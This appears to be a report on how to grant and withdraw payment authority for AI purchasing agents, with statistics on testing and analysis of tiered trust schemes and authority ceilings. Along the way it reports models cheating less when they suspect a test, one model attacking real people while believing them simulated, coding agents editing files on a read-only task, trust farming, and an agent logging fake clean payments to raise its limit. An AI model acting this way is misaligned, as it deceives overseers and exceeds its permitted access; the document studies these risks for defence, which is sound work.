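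Comparing average costs makes sense only for losses the workshop can survive. Fifty losses of $1,000 and one of $50,000 have the same total, but the single loss might close the business. So for large payments the owner has reason to demand more confidence as well as a lower failure rate. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% raises the number of clean trials needed for the $1,000 limit from 2,995 to 4,603. For some actions, no number of clean trials is enough. Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 classes and never let it perform 13 of them alone, because those are the hardest to undo. The workshop likewise sends every change to a supplier's bank details to the owner.

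A test score fits Armesto and Kolb's rule only loosely, because their probability concerns one particular action in its circumstances, while a score is an average over the test. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of ordinary invoices may succeed much less often on a handwritten credit note from a supplier that has just changed its name.

### Combining several skills

Averaging, the simplest way to combine scores, can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a tier requires an average of 70% across the three groups of payment tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 88.9% on calculation, 100% on budgets and 26.9% on dishonest sellers, so it qualifies with an average of 71.9%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70.4%, 92.6% and 46.2%, so it falls short with an average of 69.7%. The tier admits the agent that is easier to cheat because its perfect budget score offsets its low score on dishonest sellers.

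Taking the minimum prevents that. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, ties an agent's budget to three test scores: how well it keeps to constraints when instructions are compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it responds to ethical conflicts under pressure. The tier is

k = min(g₁, g₂, g₃),

where gᵢ is the highest tier whose threshold the agent's i-th score reaches. Unlike most schemes, this one does make authority depend on testing, though of general robustness rather than purchasing skills. Baxi also proves that each agent's possible loss stays bounded. That follows from the budget ceiling on each tier, however, and would hold even if the tests measured nothing useful. No one has yet tried the design in a market or a simulation.

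Baxi defends using the minimum by arguing that the three scores are almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.15. The underlying studies covered at most nine models each, and with nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The payment scores in the previous section correlate at around 0.8. But using the minimum makes sense even if the skills are related. If an agent that is good at one skill is usually good at the rest, the rule seldom changes anything, but it still matters when one score is far below the others.

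Taking the minimum across all skills blocks too much. Sonnet's trouble with dishonest sellers would also stop it from reordering glue at a fixed price. A separate gate for each permission avoids this. The owner lists the skills that a type of payment needs, and the limit for that type is the lowest limit that any of those skills supports. The workshop's tier table already works this way. The danger is that the owner leaves a necessary skill off the list. For example, the owner might omit supplier checks for payments to a familiar supplier, and the agent could then pay someone who has taken over that supplier's email account and sent a new account number.

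Requiring many skills also turns away good agents by chance. Suppose a tier requires 598 trials without a failure for each of seven skills, to show a failure rate of at most 0.5%. An agent that fails once in a thousand trials, a fifth of that rate, has only a 55% chance of passing any one test. If the results are independent, it has a 1.5% chance of passing all seven. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good agents. About 1,550 trials with up to three failures support the same 0.5% bound, and the same agent has a 93% chance of passing each test and a 59% chance of passing all seven.

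Even if an agent passes all seven skill tests, the results don't bound the failure rate of a whole purchase. If each skill fails once in a thousand payments, and the failures occur in different payments, then seven payments in a thousand fail. The owner can use tests of single skills to decide which permission to withhold, but needs a test of complete purchases to set the overall limit.

### Related cases and lucky passes

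Everything so far has assumed independent trials. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explains that an agent's steps are not independent even within one task, because each step depends on the text before it and an early misreading carries through to later steps. The paper adds that when one model does several jobs, a single flaw can make them all fail together. A workshop that uses the same model to match invoices and check the matches therefore has less protection than it appears to.

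Test cases are often related too. A tester who needs 3,000 invoices will probably write 300 and make ten versions of each. The usual correction for grouped data is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions in a group and ρ the correlation between results within it. For a realistic ρ one can borrow from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, who found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for the better models on groups of similar questions. The 3,000 invoices are then worth between about 1,070 and 1,660 independent ones. Instead of roughly $1,000, they support a limit between $360 and $550. This is a rough adjustment, and a perfect score gives the tester no help with it, because results that never vary reveal nothing about ρ.

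Kelly and colleagues mainly set out to measure consistency. They wrote 136 groups of four closely similar questions, all easy for people, and gave each question to each model six times. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The chance of answering all four versions correctly on four tries each, or sixteen out of sixteen, averaged 86%. Small differences between models grew quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

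If errors occurred independently, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries. When the better models failed in a group, they usually had trouble with just one of its four versions. A tester who uses only one version of an altered invoice may therefore pick one that the agent can handle.

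Payment tests should run each case several times to show whether a pass was luck, which Chen and colleagues' single run per task cannot show. Suppose the agent catches a duplicate invoice on five of six tries. Its single-try score is 83%, but if the tester draws four of the six tries at random, the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. Repeats of one invoice don't count as new cases in the formula for p_max.

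Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes in ordinary work. Their results are still relevant to any firm that receives scanned paperwork, because misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Leaked tests and adaptive sellers

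A clean run means little if the agent's maker has already seen the cases. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Baxi proposes drawing each audit from a large bank of cases that keeps changing. Testers also need to set the pass mark before they see the scores, because otherwise they could choose one that lets almost any agent pass. *READY or Not* set its cutoff using one group of cases and fixed it before measuring success on 375 others.

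Using new cases for each attempt does not stop an agent from eventually passing a test by chance. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly the maximum allowed has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test. If its supplier can submit it fourteen times, the chance that it passes at least once is 51%. The tester therefore has to record every attempt, including the failed ones. Similarly, Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 separate permissions, each tested at 95%, should expect to grant about five wrongly. That is the worst case, in which the agent is just short of the standard on all 100.

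Dishonest sellers are a harder problem because they choose which cases the agent faces. In Chen and colleagues' tests, requests for a second payment worked nearly three times as often as overpriced quotes. The overall success rate for the two tricks was about 25%. A seller who noticed the difference would drop the overpriced quotes and nearly double that rate without inventing a new trick. The owner should therefore base limits for hostile cases on the success rate of the most effective trick.

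Sellers also control how often a trap appears. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, but it could still fail up to 10.9% of such tasks. If one payment in 100 contains a trap, and the agent makes no other mistakes, up to 0.11% of payments fail and a $1 tolerance supports a limit of about $920. If a gang discovers the workshop and one payment in five contains a trap, the same test result supports a limit of about $46. More trials can't show how often the workshop will face traps, so the fixed monthly total still has to limit the damage.

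### When the agent may know it is a test

Real use differs from testing even when nobody is trying to cheat. Taneja and Weber describe how records from supervised work can mislead. While the owner approves every payment, the record shows how often payments fail under review, but a promoted agent works without that review. If the owner corrects a wrong quantity without recording the change and then approves the order, the log shows a purchase with no errors. Scoring what the agent proposed, before anyone changed it, removes part of this error.

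A newer difficulty is that the agent may recognise the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That figure comes from one model in one test of its conduct, and it can't be carried over to payment tests, which may look quite unlike an alignment evaluation. A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and criticises the company for leaving the effect on behaviour mostly unexplained. In its own audit, Anthropic judged that suspicion of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, but it gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

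There is some direct evidence that models behave better under observation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. If payments followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a failure rate of 0.1% in the test would mean about 0.5% in use, and the $1,000 limit should be nearer $200.

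An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably affects results for some skills more than others. If an agent confuses a box of 50 with a box of 100, suspecting a test won't correct the mistake, except perhaps by making the agent more careful. Suspicion can distort tests of choices more, such as whether the agent really checks a new supplier or only reports that it did, and whether it describes surplus board honestly to a buyer.

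A bad result is informative even if the agent thought it was being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier model tried to attack real, uninvolved people during a security test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An agent that pays a false invoice has therefore failed the test, even if it explains that the invoice looked like a test.

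The workshop can measure the effect itself. It could give the agent a hundred altered invoices labelled as a test, then give a fresh copy of the agent the same hundred mixed into a normal week's post. During the second round, the bank would hold every payment until the owner releases it. If the agent catches 99 in the first round and 90 in the second, the owner should base the limit on the 90.

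## Rules that move an agent between tiers

A test result describes an agent on the day of the test. By spring the workshop's agent may have got better at matching invoices, or its supplier may have replaced the model, so the limit the owner worked out in autumn may no longer fit. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out that ordinary access control settles who can do what only once, at setup. An agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday after a change to its prompt or model. A tiered scheme therefore needs rules for promotion and demotion, and somebody to apply them. Three proposals from 2026 give rules detailed enough to try out on the workshop.

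### Promotion by time and approval rate

In *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ranks agents like employees. An Intern may only read and report. A Junior may recommend actions or prepare purchase orders, but a person must approve each one. A Senior acts alone within set limits, such as by reordering stock, and tells people afterwards. A Principal, which here means the top rank and not the person an agent acts for, runs its whole domain and refers only unusual cases to people.

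An agent moves up by passing five gates: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. The requirements that differ most between levels are these:

| To become | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No minimum | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Technical owner, business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Those for Junior, plus penetration testing | Those for Junior, plus the security team |
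| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Those for Senior, plus adversarial testing | Those for Senior, plus a risk committee |

Every promotion also requires agreed measures of success and no critical incidents at the current level. From Senior upwards, the organisation must calculate its return on investment, find the cause of any past incident and confirm that the fix worked.

Under this framework, an agent's authority depends on its overall performance. Each agent has one level, so good price comparisons and poor supplier checks count toward the same 95% figure. The Alliance also requires a limit on the impact of each action, but lets the organisation set the amount.

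Adversarial testing comes only at the last promotion, which is late for a purchasing agent. A Senior agent already pays sellers by itself, and most of the failures in Chen and colleagues' payment tests came from tasks with dishonest sellers.

The workshop's agent also makes too few payments for the accuracy thresholds to be reliable. In four weeks as a Junior, it would propose about 46 payments. With two rejections it would score 95.7% and pass, yet by the calculation in the previous section its true failure rate could be as high as 13%. In eight weeks as a Senior it would make about 92 payments, and a single mistake would put it below the required standard of over 99%. An agent that gets 99.5% of payments right has a 63% chance of making no mistakes in that time. One that gets only 98% right, which is below the standard, still has a 16% chance. The Alliance sets a minimum time but no minimum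 number of actions, so an agent could qualify after making only five payments in eight weeks.

The Alliance describes one case, in which a healthcare IT team adopted the framework after a near miss with an automated process with too much access. The team's agent spent two weeks only observing and four weeks proposing fixes, and staff approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The Alliance does not report the number of proposals or any error rate from a period when the agent acted alone.

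Even the lowest tier needs enforcement from outside the model. RuleMesh, which sells compliance software, had three coding agents check an application against 118 data-protection requirements (*AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does*, 2026). RuleMesh intended the task to be read-only, but two of the agents edited the application's files because they had write access.

### A tier for each skill

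In their work on approval records, discussed earlier, Weber and Taneja argued against trusting software after ten clean approvals. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) replace the single ladder with a separate tier for each of an agent's skills. The workshop's agent could match invoices on its own while the owner still checked every choice of supplier.

For each skill, the agent starts by only observing. After a set number of sessions, a person may let it write drafts in isolation, and reviews every draft. At the next tier, the drafts are submitted for execution, but a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. At the highest tier, the agent carries out the skill alone, and a person steps in for exceptions.

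After that first step, promotion depends on how often people correct the agent. For a window W of consecutive outputs, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x),

where |W| is the number of outputs in the window and c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 if not. The agent moves up only if all of these hold:

- ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3}), so that people corrected it less in the current window than three windows earlier.
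- ρ(W_t) ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed maximum.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a required share of the outputs reach its pass mark.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose each window holds 50 invoices and τ is 2%. If the owner corrects six invoices in the first window, then four, three and one in the next three, the correction rate falls from 12% to 2% and the agent qualifies, though the owner may still refuse.

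Taken literally, the first condition excludes an agent that needs no corrections from the start, because it can never improve on zero. An agent with a steady 2% error rate, however, will show an "improvement" between two windows of 50 about 35% of the time by chance. The fixed maximum is a more useful test, though one correction in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of 9.1%. Weber and Taneja give no values for the maximum or the window length, so whoever deploys the agent has to choose them.

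Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't test these rules, and they describe no agent that changed tier or bought anything. The pilot used one collection of professional material and 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and one language model scored another's answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organised the material into an expert's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration and report no confidence intervals.

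The average fell by less than three points, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770.

### A trust score with dollar limits

Unlike those two schemes, *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) gives an amount for every level. It is a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, and has not been adopted as a standard. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no stream, meaning no part of the organisation had taken it up.

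A "trust authority" gives each agent between 0 and 100 points on five dimensions:

- Code attestation (CA): whether someone has verified the agent's code against its declared specification.
- Execution success (ES): the share of past payments without an anomaly, dispute or reversal.
- Behavioural consistency (BC): how closely amounts, payees and timing follow the agent's usual pattern.
- Operational tenure (OT): how long the agent has been registered and active.
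- Anomaly history (AH): fewer and milder anomalies earn more points.

Each dimension counts for a fifth:

raw = 0.2 × (CA + ES + BC + OT + AH)

score = raw + bonus − dormancy penalty, cut off at 0 and 100.

Each successful payment adds half a point to the bonus, up to 30 points. The agent loses 2 points for an attempt to exceed the limit, 5 for an anomaly, 10 for a failed identity check, 15 for repeated payments close to the limit, and 20 for three or more simultaneous anomalies. The total determines how much the agent may spend.

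| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score that qualifies | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Most the agent may pay at once | $0 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Most it may pay in a day | $0 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 | $200,000 |

An agent with 100 points on four dimensions and none on the fifth has a raw score of 0.2 × 400 = 80, which is enough for the top level before any bonus. If the zero is for code attestation, the agent may pay $50,000 at a time once it has served the waiting periods, even though nobody has confirmed that it runs the code its developer declared. Sharif allows other weights, up to 0.40 for one dimension. If the dimension with the zero has that weight, the agent scores 60 and may still pay $1,000.

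The bonus makes it even easier for high scores to offset a low one. After 60 successful payments, about five weeks' work at the workshop, an agent can have the full 30 bonus points and need a raw score of only 50 for the top level. It can reach 50 with zero for code attestation and 62.5 on each of the other dimensions. If execution success is the percentage of payments that succeed, sellers or customers could have disputed or reversed 36 of the agent's 96 payments, and the bonus rules list no deduction for a dispute.

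No dimension of Sharif's scheme directly tests whether the agent can buy well. Code attestation shows that the agent runs the declared software, but that software may be bad at checking suppliers. An agent that pays 8% too much for hinges every month scores well on success, because nobody disputes the bill, and on consistency, because it does the same thing each time. The scheme bases amounts on a payment record, without measuring competence at any skill. It is better suited to spotting a stolen credential, since a thief's payments are likely to differ from the agent's usual ones.

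Even a long clean record would not justify the top limit by the standards of the previous section. *ATTP* (2026), a broader draft by Sharif from June, uses the same levels and amounts but requires at least 500 successful actions before the last promotion. After 500 payments without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, if a failure loses the whole sum, the expected loss on each $50,000 payment is about $300.

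### Who checks what

| Scheme | Evidence | Who judges it | One level for all skills? | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Accuracy or approval rate, uptime, security checks, incidents | The organisation's own staff | Yes | The organisation chooses |
| Weber and Taneja | Corrections to one skill's outputs, sometimes an automatic score | The person who supervises the skill | No | None |
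| Sharif | Code attestation, payment record, time, anomalies | The trust authority | Yes | $0 to $50,000 |

In all three, at least part of the evidence can be checked by someone other than the agent, who may not be independent of whoever wants the promotion. A large company can divide the Alliance's sign-offs among several people, but at the workshop one cabinetmaker acts as technical owner, business owner and risk committee. Sharif's June draft lets operators run their own trust authority, so a seller who looks up a score also needs to know who issued it.

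Outside audit is still mostly a plan. Carrington (2026), in *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework*, found that the framework's creator, MassiveScale.AI, had announced an assessment and a third-party audit but had only a waiting list for each. Self-assessment currently takes their place. In its *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), Microsoft judged its own toolkit for governing agents against the framework's 25 requirements and found 18 fully met and seven partly met. Microsoft states that this is neither a certification nor an audit. The assessment also covers only the software around an agent, so the workshop could not use it to judge whether a particular agent recognises a false invoice.

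The proposals also disagree about how much a person should decide. Weber and Taneja require a human to authorise every promotion. Sharif's August draft promotes an agent on its score alone once the waiting period is over, while the June draft requires the principal to confirm the last step by hand. Sato, in another Internet-Draft, leaves the most to human judgement. Sato's behaviour score only recommends changes to an agent's authority, which a person accepts or rejects. This protects the owner from a flawed formula, provided the owner has a better basis for deciding than the formula.

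The workshop could keep a tier for each skill, as Weber and Taneja propose, and put a dollar limit on each tier, as Sharif does. To be promoted, an agent would have to pass a test of that skill, large enough to support the new limit, and then do real work under review for a period. None of the three schemes, as published, does all of this.

### When approvals hide mistakes

The Alliance describes its 95% threshold as an acceptance rate in one place and as accuracy in another. The two can be far apart. Let a be the share of the agent's proposals that are right and c the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a good proposal, then

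accepted = 1 − (1 − a) × c

correct after review = a + (1 − a) × c.

For an agent that is right 90% of the time:

| Errors the reviewer catches | Proposals accepted | Payments correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

The agent is equally good in every row. An owner who misses more than half of its errors will promote it to Senior, because careless review raises its acceptance rate. An owner who catches most of the errors might also promote it, because careful review leaves very few bad payments on the bank statement. In both cases the review ends with the promotion, and one payment in ten then goes wrong.

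Weber and Taneja admit that their correction rate may be low because the agent is skilled or because the reviewer has stopped checking. The human authorisation is little help here, because that same reviewer is likely to authorise the promotion. They recommend monitoring reviewers' attentiveness with periodic seeded checks, which place known errors among the real items.

At the workshop, a bookkeeper could slip 20 false invoices into the agent's proposals over a few months and have the bank block payment of any the owner approves. If the owner stops ten, the catch rate, c, is about 50%, and an owner who corrects 4% of the agent's own proposals should assume that about 8% are wrong. This estimate is rough, because ten out of 20 is compatible with a catch rate from 27% to 73%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 5% and 15%. Even so, it would give an owner who had taken 4% as the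 full error rate good reason to delay the promotion. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, though, and an owner who expects them may read more carefully for a while.

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) addresses the other half of the problem, the quality that reviewers add. It proposes keeping separate records of the agent's raw output and the output released after correction, and granting authority based only on the raw output. In a worked example, an agent has a raw success rate of 0.667, and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The corrected rate is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90, which makes the agent look 35% better than it is. In simulations, rules that used only the corrected rate granted 36% too much authority.

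Like the theory, the simulator that produced that last number assumes that the reviewer's catch rate never changes, each result is either right or wrong, and the agents don't adapt to being reviewed. Azevedo also reconstructed a software-delivery process with 2,400 items, in which one stage had a raw rate of 0.62 and a corrected rate of 0.90. The gap between the two rates will differ in other processes. To apply the rule, an organisation needs only the formula above and a copy of each proposal saved before anyone edits it.

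An error that the owner overlooks enters Azevedo's raw record as a success, even if the proposal was saved. The workshop therefore needs the saved proposals to remove the effect of the owner's improvements, and the seeded checks to show roughly what the owner missed. Tests with known answers avoid most of this difficulty because they don't rely on anyone's attention.

### Records built up to gain authority

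A dishonest developer can also make a payment record misleading by having an agent behave well until it is promoted, then use the higher limit for fraud. Sharif calls this trust farming. It mainly threatens sellers and platforms that rely on the score of an agent they don't know. An owner like the cabinetmaker, who has nothing to gain from cheating the workshop, is less at risk.

Sharif's August draft requires an agent to spend at least seven days at L1, 14 at L2 and 30 at L3 before moving up. Payments between agents of the same developer earn no bonus, and a developer's agents share a total daily limit, so that nobody can get around the rules by registering many agents. The trust authority flags any payment more than five times the agent's average. It also hides the separate dimension scores from the public, so that an attacker cannot look for the easiest one to raise.

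Some of these are weaker than they look. The agent's owner, who is the attacker in trust farming, can still see the dimension scores, but an honest seller who looks up an agent with 80 points cannot see that the missing 20 are for unverified code. A $5 payment also earns the same half-point bonus as a $900 one, so a record of trivial purchases counts as much as a record of serious ones.

The safeguards can also block honest agents. Three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the limit count as probing, and the trust authority must block the agent at once. The workshop's agent would trigger this rule if it were at L2 and paid three $90 invoices within an hour. In the June draft, the sign of probing is instead a rising series of amounts, such as $1, $5, $10, $50 and $100, which seems less likely to occur in ordinary work.

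Sharif lists as a residual risk that a patient attacker can still reach the top level. Sharif estimates that this takes 60 days or more, although the draft's waiting periods add up to only 51. The remaining defences are the finite limits, closer auditing at L4, and the argument that running a legitimate business for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in.

That argument holds only if behaving honestly costs the attacker more than the theft would bring in. Sharif puts the most an L4 agent could lose to a thief before likely detection at $200,000, which is one day's limit. Spread over 51 days of preparation, that is about $3,900 a day, and the attacker also keeps whatever the agent buys in the meantime. At L3 the figure is $5,000 after 21 days, or about $240 a day, so the argument is more likely to hold there. The last promotion is worth waiting for because the limit per payment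 rises from $1,000 to $50,000.

The June draft is stricter. It requires 24 hours and 5 successful actions for the first promotion, then 7 days and 20 actions, 30 days and 100 actions, and 90 days and 500 actions. The waits total 128 days, and a new limit does not take effect until a day after the promotion. Sharif presented this draft as replacing the first version of the payment draft, but then reissued the payment draft in August with the shorter waits and no minimum counts. The June draft was due to expire on 5 December 2026. Its minimum counts would be hard on a small honest firm. At 50 payments a month, the workshop would need ten months for the last step alone, while a business making thousands of payments a week could reach 500 in days and would then only have to wait out the rest of the 90 days.

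An agent that behaves better when it can tell that it is on probation would produce a misleading record even if no human planned it. The evidence on test awareness in the previous section makes this a reasonable worry. With or without a human plan, the best protection is to count a record only towards payments like those it contains, and to test the agent before it makes larger ones.

### Moving an agent down

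Demotion usually shouldn't wait for a person's approval, though promotion can. Weber and Taneja demote a skill automatically when its correction rate passes a set value or when the agent's inputs look too different from familiar ones. To regain the tier, the agent must meet the whole promotion condition again, with a new authorisation. Because each skill has its own tier, an agent that starts to mismatch invoices loses permission to match them but can still compare prices.

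The Alliance's framework demotes the whole agent. According to RuleMesh, a critical incident at any level sends it back to Intern, and three minor incidents within an evaluation period lower it one level. The significance of three incidents depends on payment volume. They would be 6% of a month's payments for the workshop, which makes 50, but 0.06% for a firm that makes 5,000.

A rule based on the error rate avoids that problem, but it can demote an agent for bad luck. Suppose the workshop's agent has a steady error rate of 2%, and the owner demotes it after any month with three or more errors. The agent has an 8% chance of reaching that threshold in any given month, so the chance of at least one undeserved demotion over a year is about 62%. Raising the threshold to five errors reduces that to about 4%, but it also makes real deterioration harder to detect. If the agent's error rate rises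 to 10%, the three-error rule detects the change in the first month 89% of the time, while the five-error rule does so only 57% of the time.

The owner should probably accept the undeserved demotions. At the $2 a question assumed earlier, approving a month's payments by hand costs $100, while a single missed fraud at tier 3 can cost $2,000. The error rate also shouldn't be the only trigger. One $2,000 payment to a fraudster is a 2% error rate for the month, which wouldn't trigger either threshold, so a loss of that size needs its own rule.

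Sharif's August draft demotes agents by lowering their scores, but the deduction can be too small to work. An agent that has been idle for 90 days or more loses 30 points, which Sharif says effectively drops it to L0. Yet an agent with a raw score of 100 and the full bonus has 130 points before the cut-off, so it still has 100 after the deduction and stays at the top level. An agent with exactly 80 points falls to 50 and may still pay $100 at a time. The penalty ends as soon as the agent is active again, without a new test. The June draft adds a firmer rule for misconduct, under which one critical anomaly moves an agent from L4 straight to L2.

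Demotion protects only later payments, even when it is quick. Carrington's main criticism of the Alliance's framework is that its monitoring detects a deviation after the agent has acted. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email has valid credentials and a good record until the money is gone. Demotion also has to take effect in every system that gives the agent permissions. Microsoft reports that its toolkit can reduce an agent's authority in several places but has no single controller to coordinate them, so an agent might lose its tier in one place and keep its access in another.

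Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a corrected output: the person's own method has changed, the agent has regressed, or the standard of judgement has shifted. If the owner switches to cheaper hinges, for example, the agent will keep choosing the old ones for a while, and the owner will correct it. The agent needs to be told the new preference, and a demotion would only delay the orders. Since the causes are hard to tell apart at the time, the owner can reduce the agent's limit and then look into the reason.

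A new model is the hardest case, because nothing has gone wrong yet. RuleMesh reports that under the Alliance's framework a change of model resets the evaluation entirely. Sharif's drafts keep the score when the agent's signing keys change, but have no rule for a change of model. The reset is safer, but climbing from Intern to the top level takes at least 14 weeks, so an agent whose supplier releases a new model every three months would never reach it. Tests shorten the wait, and running the 598 cases that support a $200 limit costs about $155 at the $0.26 per task that GPT-6.1 Sol averaged, not counting the work of writing them. By comparison, approving the roughly 160 payments due in 14 weeks would take about $320 of the owner's time.

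## Fixed ceilings and grants that lapse

Any promotion rule can go wrong. A tired owner may approve bad proposals, a fraudster's agent may build up a clean record, or a test may leave out a trick that a seller later uses. If nothing limits how much authority the agent can gain, such a mistake can cost everything in the account. Zhang and Zhang therefore propose an outer limit that does not change with performance. They also specify when a grant should lapse because the agent or its job has changed.

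### Authority under a ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the owner fixes three things when making a grant. The first is a ceiling, B, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under the grant. An effect is a type of action together with what it touches, such as "pay a listed supplier up to $5,000 from the workshop's account". The second is the authority the agent starts with, which lies within B. The third is the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

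As the work proceeds, the software around the agent proposes new levels of authority, and a monitor that the agent cannot alter applies one rule:

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B.

P_t^prop is the proposed authority at time t, P_t is the authority the agent gets, and ∩ means the monitor keeps only what lies in both sets. If the software proposes $8,000 under a $5,000 ceiling, the agent gets $5,000. If it proposes payments to strangers and B covers only listed suppliers, the monitor removes the permission to pay strangers.

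Authority may shrink at any time without evidence, but an increase needs whatever evidence the grant specifies. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has a similar asymmetry: any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. The monitor treats a change that is neither clearly up nor down as an increase. For example, swapping "up to $200 to listed suppliers" for "up to $50 to anyone" needs evidence because it lowers the amount but lets the agent pay recipients who aren't on the list.

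Giving the agent whatever its current task needs is risky because the agent works out those needs from its own memory and plans, and an attacker may have tampered with both. An agent whose memory contains a fictitious supplier may conclude that it needs $4,000 to pay that supplier. For this reason, only a new grant from the owner can replace B.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer for running agents, includes a ceiling of this kind. The operator specifies the ceiling at the start, and permissions derived from it can only match or narrow it. Like Zhang and Zhang's model, it limits what an agent can do but doesn't measure how well the agent does it.

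### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot cause a protected effect outside the ceilings the user has issued, however the agent changes. They call this non-amplification. The theorem depends on four assumptions, and the workshop could easily break any of them.

- Every payment goes through the monitor. This fails if the agent also has the login for the workshop's online banking.
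- The monitor's view of a request covers everything the request will do. A $60 order that also starts a monthly subscription breaks this assumption if the monitor sees only the $60.
- The agent's active authority, and any authority it hands to another agent, lies inside a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent cannot change the monitor. An agent that can edit its own limits in the bank's dashboard has no ceiling.

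The proof is a short chain. Take any payment that the monitor allows. Its real effects are no wider than the request, the request lies inside the agent's active authority, and that authority lies inside the ceiling:

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B,

where Eff is what action a really does when the agent is in state S_t, Req is what the monitor checked, and ⊆ means "lies inside". No payment takes another route, so the same holds for all of them. A longer version of the proof covers sub-agents by tracing the delegation back, step by step, to a grant from the user.

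The result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, and Zhang and Zhang construct a case to show this. A coding agent may run tests but may not use the network. Its software loads a network tool without reporting it to the monitor, and the test program starts sending its output to an outside server. The monitor still receives a request to run local tests, so it allows the request. Each further run sends out more data, and nothing limits the number of runs.

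Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only unpermitted payments. It doesn't cover unwanted payments within the ceiling, such as one for an overpriced box of hinges. It also applies to each effect separately, so a hundred payments of $5,000 all satisfy it. The longer version of the model adds a budget for the number of actions. With a budget of five payments, the workshop could lose $25,000, which is the monthly total in its tier 3. A cap on total dollars spent would suit the workshop better, because a count treats a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike.

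An owner who has issued several grants also has to consider their combined effect. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's active policies allows it. This makes it easy to set a separate limit for each supplier, but a forgotten emergency policy for $5,000 would let the agent spend $5,000 at a time, however low the everyday limit. The protocol does require a person to authorise any change that broadens the agent's permissions.

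### Evidence the agent can produce itself

Suppose the workshop's agent starts with a limit of $100 per payment under a $5,000 ceiling. Each run of fifty clean payments raises the limit, and a payment counts as clean if the agent's own log records it as clean. Zhang and Zhang's Proposition 4 applies if the agent could behave in a way that produces the evidence for every increase up to the ceiling. In that case, their analysis cannot guarantee a bound below $5,000, even on the first day.

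A well-behaved agent would never try this, but one following planted instructions could place fifty $5 orders for glue, log them as successes and do the same at each level. The starting limit of $100 would slow it down without stopping it.

The low limit is still useful against accidents. While it applies, an agent that confuses two pack sizes can waste at most $100 on an order. Zhang and Zhang call this a reliability mechanism rather than a security boundary. They add that its benefit tends to fade, because the evidence an agent has earned does not expire, so its limit rises to the ceiling and stays there. They suggest withdrawing authority that the agent has not used for a while. The agent could earn it back the same way, so this lowers the likely loss but not the guaranteed bound.

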